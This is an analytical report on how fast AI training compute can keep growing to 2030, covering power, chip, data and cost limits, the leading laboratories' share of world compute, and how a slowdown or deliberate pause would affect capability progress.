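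The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become 4 times as energy-efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last 3 times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

On the supply side, it expected American data centres to have 90 GW of capacity by 2030, including 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might control a third of that 30 GW and use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for a single training run.

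The supply estimate is already out of date. The world's AI chips need about 31 GW, and about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, so American AI capacity was probably above 20 GW in 2026. Epoch AI had deliberately relied on forecasts from utilities and outside analysts, which proved far too low. Efficiency has also improved faster than Epoch AI assumed. With efficiency improving 40% a year, the training run would need about 3 GW.

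The assumption that the run would last seven months is doubtful, because methods improve quickly and there is little sign that laboratories want to train one model for that long. A 72-day run, like Llama's, would need 9 GW even with the better chips.

Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30% to 100% a year and each chip to become 44% faster annually, which together imply growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The measured rate since 2024 is about 2.5-fold, in the upper half of that range. Epoch AI also correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not wafers, as the bottlenecks.

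The weakest assumption in Epoch AI's projection is the share of the world's compute that one training run can use, for which its central figure was 26%. OpenAI had only about 11% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and half of that was serving users. Even if the other half all went into one run, leaving nothing for experiments, the run would use only 5% to 6% of the world's compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes almost 20 million H100 equivalents, so at that share the world would need about 370 million. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach that total in early 2029. The conclusion that such a run is possible by 2030 therefore still holds, but with a much smaller margin.

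The limit set by data is harder to judge. In 2024 the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web held perhaps 500 trillion. A developer following Hoffmann's rule could use 30 times as much text to train a model 30 times as large, which would take 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might double the supply of data.

Developers no longer follow that rule. If they train on 100 times as much text per parameter, the upper end of Patel and Han's estimate, the same 500 trillion tokens support a run only a hundredth as large. That is 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice Grok 4's total. Developers would already be close to running out of existing text if they relied on it alone, but they have turned to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, both of which Epoch AI left out of its estimate. The study suggests that a model that reasons at length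 can produce text good enough to train a model ten times its scale, but that generating the text takes about as much compute as the training. Data may therefore limit growth by doubling the compute each run needs, without stopping it.

Communication delays are the least restrictive limit on the size of training runs. Chips must exchange results after each batch of text before they can begin the next. Each exchange between sites at opposite ends of an 11,000 km fibre loop takes at least 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million batches in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the projected size.

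Memory, not power, has been the tightest constraint in 2026, so the study's ranking of constraints is wrong for now. Its main conclusion has held up better. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, came less than a year after the study and used well above the compute implied by 4-fold annual growth. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year from that run, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the middle of 2030.

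Later assessments agree that growth is physically possible. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 judges it technically feasible until about 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will keep growing exponentially. It lists the most likely reasons for a slowdown as including shortages of chips or energy, a loss of investor confidence and tight regulation. But growth can be feasible without companies being willing to pay for it. The 2024 study put the cost of the necessary hardware at hundreds of billions of dollars and mostly did not examine whether companies would choose to invest that much.

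### Forecasts for 2027

Most near-term forecasts come from companies that benefit when others believe them. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. If price-performance improves by 30 to 49% a year, that revenue would buy

1.75 × 1.30 to 1.49 ≈ 2.3 to 2.6 times as much computing power

or roughly the present growth rate. Nvidia gains from early orders, but it has also committed $203 billion to parts for that year, so this forecast is more than talk.

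Bank of America forecasts $1.16 trillion in capital expenditure for 2027. If that covers about the same companies as the $777 billion that Vanguard reports for 2026, spending would grow by about 50%, down from 87% in 2026. With the same rate of improvement in price-performance, the companies would add 1.9 to 2.2 times as much compute in 2027 as in 2026. Banks also have an interest in this spending, since they earn fees when these companies sell shares and bonds.

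OpenAI has the most ambitious plans. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast is for its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its electrical capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 GW in 2025, and its computing power would grow about 3.5-fold a year. However, a company raising money has an incentive to forecast growth, and some of the capacity may arrive late.

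### How long the leading laboratories can outgrow the world

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's chip supply only while other users hold chips that they can take over or outbid others for. Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last. Suppose the two have 20% of the world's compute and grow 4-fold a year while the world grows 3-fold. After t years, their share is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

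The October estimate of growth in chip sales was lower, at 2.5-fold. With that figure, the share grows by 60% a year instead of 33%:

| Combined share | World grows 3-fold | World grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 80% | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 100% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |

Their actual share was about 18% at the end of 2025. Starting from that figure, their share would reach 80% in early 2029 with the slower world growth, rather than in early 2031.

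The two laboratories' growth would constrain other users earlier. If world compute starts at 100 units and grows 2.5-fold a year, those users would have 80 units at first, 170 after one year and 305 after two. In the third year their total would fall to 283, so Google, Meta and the others would together have to give up chips. They are unlikely to do so willingly, and long-term contracts already cover much of the capacity. SpaceX did rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but it had a newer site to move to.

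The headroom shrinks further if other laboratories also keep growing. The five largest laboratories held 38% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and their compute grew about 4-fold that year. If they kept that pace while the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would pass 80% in 1.6 years, around the middle of 2027.

Current plans are less extreme than this. OpenAI plans to have 12 GW and Anthropic 7 GW at the end of 2027, for a total of 19 GW, up from 3.3 GW two years earlier. Allowing for more efficient chips, their combined compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, raising their share to about a third. The headroom therefore probably lasts through 2027, even if both companies carry out their plans in full, but not to 2030 at anything close to the present pace.

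### What 4-fold growth would cost

Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's compute, theirs can grow 4-fold a year only if the total does. Spending would then have to grow at

4 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 3.1-fold a year

or 2.7-fold if price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year. Epoch AI takes $1 trillion as a possible starting point for AI capital expenditure in 2027. It puts that sum at almost 1% of world output, which implies output of roughly $110 trillion. Holding output constant gives the following results for 2030:

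| Yearly growth in new compute | Yearly gain in price-performance | AI investment in 2030 ($ trillion) | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 30% | 29 | 26% |
| 4-fold | 49% | 19 | 18% |
| 2.5-fold | 30% | 7.1 | 6% |
| 2.5-fold | 49% | 4.7 | 4% |
| 1.3-fold | 30% | 1 | 1% |

The first year's increase would be even steeper than the table suggests. In the earlier illustration, companies add 81 million H100e in 2027 and end the year with 134 million. To quadruple that stock in 2028, they would have to add 401 million, almost five times as many as in 2027.

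The main reason to expect compute growth to slow is the share of the economy it would take. Epoch AI reports that the share of American output going into AI data centres, hardware and networking has already doubled during the boom, from 0.7% to 1.4% in early 2026. Several more doublings would take so much money from the rest of the economy that they would need an extraordinary justification. Toby Ord also expects growth to slow from about 2027, and his argument that each gain in capability costs far more than the last makes the spending harder to justify.

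OpenAI's reported compute budget to 2030 implies that its spending on compute will grow about 1.6-fold a year, which would buy 2.1 to 2.4 times as much compute each year as the year before.

Even if spending stayed at its 2027 level, computing capacity would still grow substantially. If price-performance improved by 30% a year, companies would add 106 million H100e in 2028, 137 million in 2029 and 179 million in 2030. Total compute would take three years to quadruple, instead of one.

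### Could AI pay for its own growth?

The argument against a slowdown is that sufficiently useful AI would increase how much the world can afford to spend on compute. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. If AI could replace human labour in much of the economy, capturing even a small part of that sum would justify investing trillions of dollars. Standard economic models also predict that economic growth could become ten or more times faster if AI replaced most or all human labour, which would raise world output above $110 trillion.

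In the first row of the table, companies invest about $43 trillion from 2027 to 2030. If owning and running the equipment costs 22% of its price each year, as in the data-centre model described earlier, annual AI revenue would have to reach at least $9.4 trillion by 2030 to cover this, or 16% of what the world's workers now earn. OpenAI's forecast of its 2030 revenue and analysts' forecasts for Anthropic total about $1 trillion.

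Even 2.5-fold growth would require $2.2 to $3 trillion a year. Other AI businesses would contribute some of that, but the laboratories also have costs besides compute. Present growth rates can therefore last until 2030 only if AI earns considerably more than its most successful developers and their analysts predict.

The 2024 study suggested that a model such as GPT-5 earning over $20 billion within a year of release would help convince investors, and OpenAI's total revenue run rate passed that level within months of GPT-5's release. But the investment has to come before the automation it is meant to fund. In 2028, investors would have to finance several trillion dollars of chips based on what AI might do in 2030, and chip factories would have had to start expanding even earlier. Fast economic growth could sustain the build-out once that growth began, but could not easily fund it in the years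 before.

### How a slowdown would affect capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much slower compute growth would delay progress. They measure progress by time horizon, using data from the evaluation organisation METR. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the quality of algorithms, E is the compute available for experiments, and F is a function to be estimated from the data. In the second equation, which describes research, λ measures how strongly progress speeds up with more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

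Over time, algorithms in this model improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If a laboratory divides its compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, both sources of progress depend on the same growth rate. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute each grew exponentially, and the model can reproduce this only if every doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same factor. The result is a simple rule:

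growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of R&D compute

These are exponential rates, so halving the growth rate of compute means slowing from 4-fold a year to 2-fold. The time horizon would then take twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose makers trained every size in nearly the same way. In both families, time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.454, so ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model divided its compute between parameters and text. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only two families and many of the horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. The gains also appeared to level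 off slightly among the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, it would reach the same milestone seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer still, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would come seven years late instead of two.

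OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so those dates may be too late. Compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the past. If that continues and OpenAI's compute grows 2.1-fold to 2.4-fold a year, the doubling time of the horizon would lengthen from 7 months to roughly 9 to 11 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) calculates that going from a horizon of 39 minutes to one month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. At one doubling every 11 months, it would take more than 7 years.

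The model's most questionable assumption is that experimental compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress. This rules out what researchers call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If their number kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth rate of compute halved, the growth of time horizons would slow by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could matter more, because their number could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* therefore predicts a milder slowdown, in which more investment in algorithms makes up for part of the lost compute and the automation of research could speed progress up again.

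The proportional rule also fits poorly with the acceleration that followed the first reasoning models, because the growth of laboratories' compute changed much less. The rule is best read as an estimate for a period without a discovery like reasoning models.

### Deliberate restraint

Developers could also slow down by choice. In 2026 some training was paused, and some people publicly called for pacing the development of AI. The effect of such restraint on compute growth depends on whether it stops chips from being used or from being made.

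Builders keep adding data centre capacity during a pause in training. Total compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, or 27% in three months. If a laboratory postpones a 100-day training run by three months and its capacity grows at that rate, the run will take 79 days, so the laboratory recovers three weeks of the delay. A longer pause leaves more unused capacity at its end. A pause gives safety research more time, but progress afterwards could be unusually fast.

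OpenAI's compute costs about $1 billion a week in 2026, and perhaps half of that is for research. If the company paused its research and left those chips idle, it would lose roughly $500 million a week. While chips are scarce, a pause would cost less than that, because OpenAI could use many of the idle chips to serve customers.

Halting construction has a more lasting effect, because companies cannot catch up later with chips that were never made. If companies installed nothing in 2028, the world would end that year with 134 million H100e instead of the 337 million in the earlier illustration. Suppliers would probably cut their expansion too, so the delay could last longer than the halt.

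A pause in construction would also be much harder to arrange. One laboratory can stop its own training run, but construction depends on chipmakers, cloud companies and lenders whose contracts run for years. There is no sign that the year's pauses reduced orders for new capacity. Nvidia's purchase commitments more than tripled between April and October 2026.

If laboratories released no better models for a year or two, customers might spend less than lenders had expected, and the laboratories would order fewer chips. Construction could then slow, though chips already on order would keep arriving for a year or more.
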